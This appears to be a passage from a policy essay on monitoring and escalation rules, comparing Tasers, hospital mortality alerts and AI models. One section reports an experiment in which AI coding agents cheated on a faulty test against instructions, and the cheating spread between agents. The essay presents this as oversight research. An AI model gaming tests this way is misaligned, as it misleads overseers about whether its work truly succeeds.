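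Developers can also randomly assign users to two versions of a model and compare the versions over the same week. A jailbreak that spreads online would then affect both versions, while a fault in the update would affect only the updated one. This is harder with Tasers because a police force cannot switch thousands of officers between two weapons at random.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitors should treat a model's interactions as a connected sequence, because users adapt to earlier answers and model updates change later ones. If an alarm indicates a lasting change, the old baseline may no longer be valid and the developer may have to build a new one. Replacing the baseline is statistically sound, but the developer might set the new one at a worse level and stop getting alarms. The developer should keep the original safety limit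 even if it updates its estimate of what is normal.

AI agents that work together can also copy one another's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test. The agents could pass the test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In the main experiments, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 per cent when they could see that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work.

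An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who saw the cheats went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents cut the share who cheated after three rounds from 30 to 12 per cent.

The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Results also varied widely by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. So contagion is not inevitable, but a developer cannot assume that 256 agents provide 256 independent pieces of evidence. If the correlation between agents in the same network were 0.1, the 256 agents would provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones (256 ÷ (1 + 255 × 0.1)).

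Because one accepted cheat can spread, the first should trigger a review without waiting for the rate to rise. The response should include removing the cheat from the agents' shared records, since labelling it as rejected may not be enough. Moving from single agents to teams should also count as a modification, even if the model is unchanged, because results from agents working alone may be a poor guide to how they behave together.

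### Who receives the alarm and who can relax the rule

An alert should go to the responsible organisation and an outside body at the same time. Imperial College London, for example, sends its alerts about a hospital trust to the trust's chief executive and copies them to the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator. The regulator also receives the alerts that Imperial's researchers decide not to send to the trust.

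Mid Staffordshire shows why the copy matters. In 2007 Imperial's charts identified high death rates at the hospital trust. Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010) recounts that the board initially blamed coding errors. The regulator at the time, the Healthcare Commission, investigated and found "shocking" emergency care. Coding errors were a possible explanation, and the Healthcare Commission (2009) had analysts check for them before following up an alert. But the organisation under suspicion should not be able to close the case by offering that explanation.

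Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, followed up 204 later alerts. The regulator asked hospitals to investigate 154 of them. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69 per cent of these cases, and thought failings might have affected patients in 25 per cent. This suggests that many alerts were useful, although reviewing patients' notes at a hospital without an alert might also have revealed room for improvement.

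The system had weaknesses too. Hospitals received the letter a median of 15 weeks after the death rate crossed the threshold, which would be far too slow for a chatbot update. The regulator pursued only 44 per cent of repeat alerts for the same condition, compared with 79 per cent of other alerts. Some repeats may have duplicated an existing investigation, but a second alert can also mean that the response to the first failed. A rule for Tasers or AI should normally require a stronger response to a second alert.

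The rule should also specify what must happen next and by when. For an AI model, it might require the developer to check the data within a day, restore the previous version if the rise is real and unexplained, and report the cause to a regulator within two weeks. Reversible steps should need less evidence than permanent ones. Before deciding whether to give up Tasers altogether, a police force could withdraw one Taser model or stop issuing the weapons to new officers while it investigates.

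An escalation trigger will fail if the outside body depends entirely on the organisation's own account. California's regulators relied on Cruise's account and did not know that one of its cars had dragged a woman. The outside body therefore needs access to the underlying records. It should also be able to order a pause, or at least promptly refer the case to someone who can.

Operators should be free to tighten a rule at any time, but relaxing it should require an outside body's approval and published reasons. Otherwise they can drop the rule when it becomes inconvenient, as police chiefs did when they lowered the threshold for retrospective facial recognition after forces complained about losing leads. Some rules will turn out to be badly designed, and people would learn to ignore a trigger that goes off every week. But any change should apply only to future results, and any review the old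 rule already required should still go ahead.

### Where the comparison fails

Police officers are named and relatively few. A force can retrain an officer who uses a Taser too readily, or withdraw their authorisation, without changing how anyone else behaves. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so there may be no single bad copy to remove. This makes a faulty model more dangerous, because it can harm many people at once, but also easier to fix, because the developer can replace every copy on its servers. The model's users may be anonymous, and a banned user can often open another account.

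Harm from a Taser is usually visible, and even if a heart problem begins later, the officer generally knows whom they shocked. Someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never realise it was bad, and a flaw an AI agent leaves in a company's software may go unnoticed for years. Driverless cars are closer to Tasers, since a crash leaves damage at a known location. Triggers based on reported injuries will therefore work better for Tasers and cars than for chatbots.

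When an officer draws a Taser without firing it, the national figures usually depend on that officer filling in a form. Hosted AI systems can record every conversation automatically, including those in which nothing went wrong, which makes exposure much easier to measure. But the Home Office publishes national totals of Taser use, while AI companies keep most of their logs private. OpenAI could estimate how many of its users showed signs of suicidal planning, but outsiders could not check the estimate against the conversations. Better monitoring of Tasers mostly requires officers to record more, while better monitoring of hosted AI models mostly requires companies to let outsiders examine their existing records, with safeguards for the privacy of the people in those conversations.
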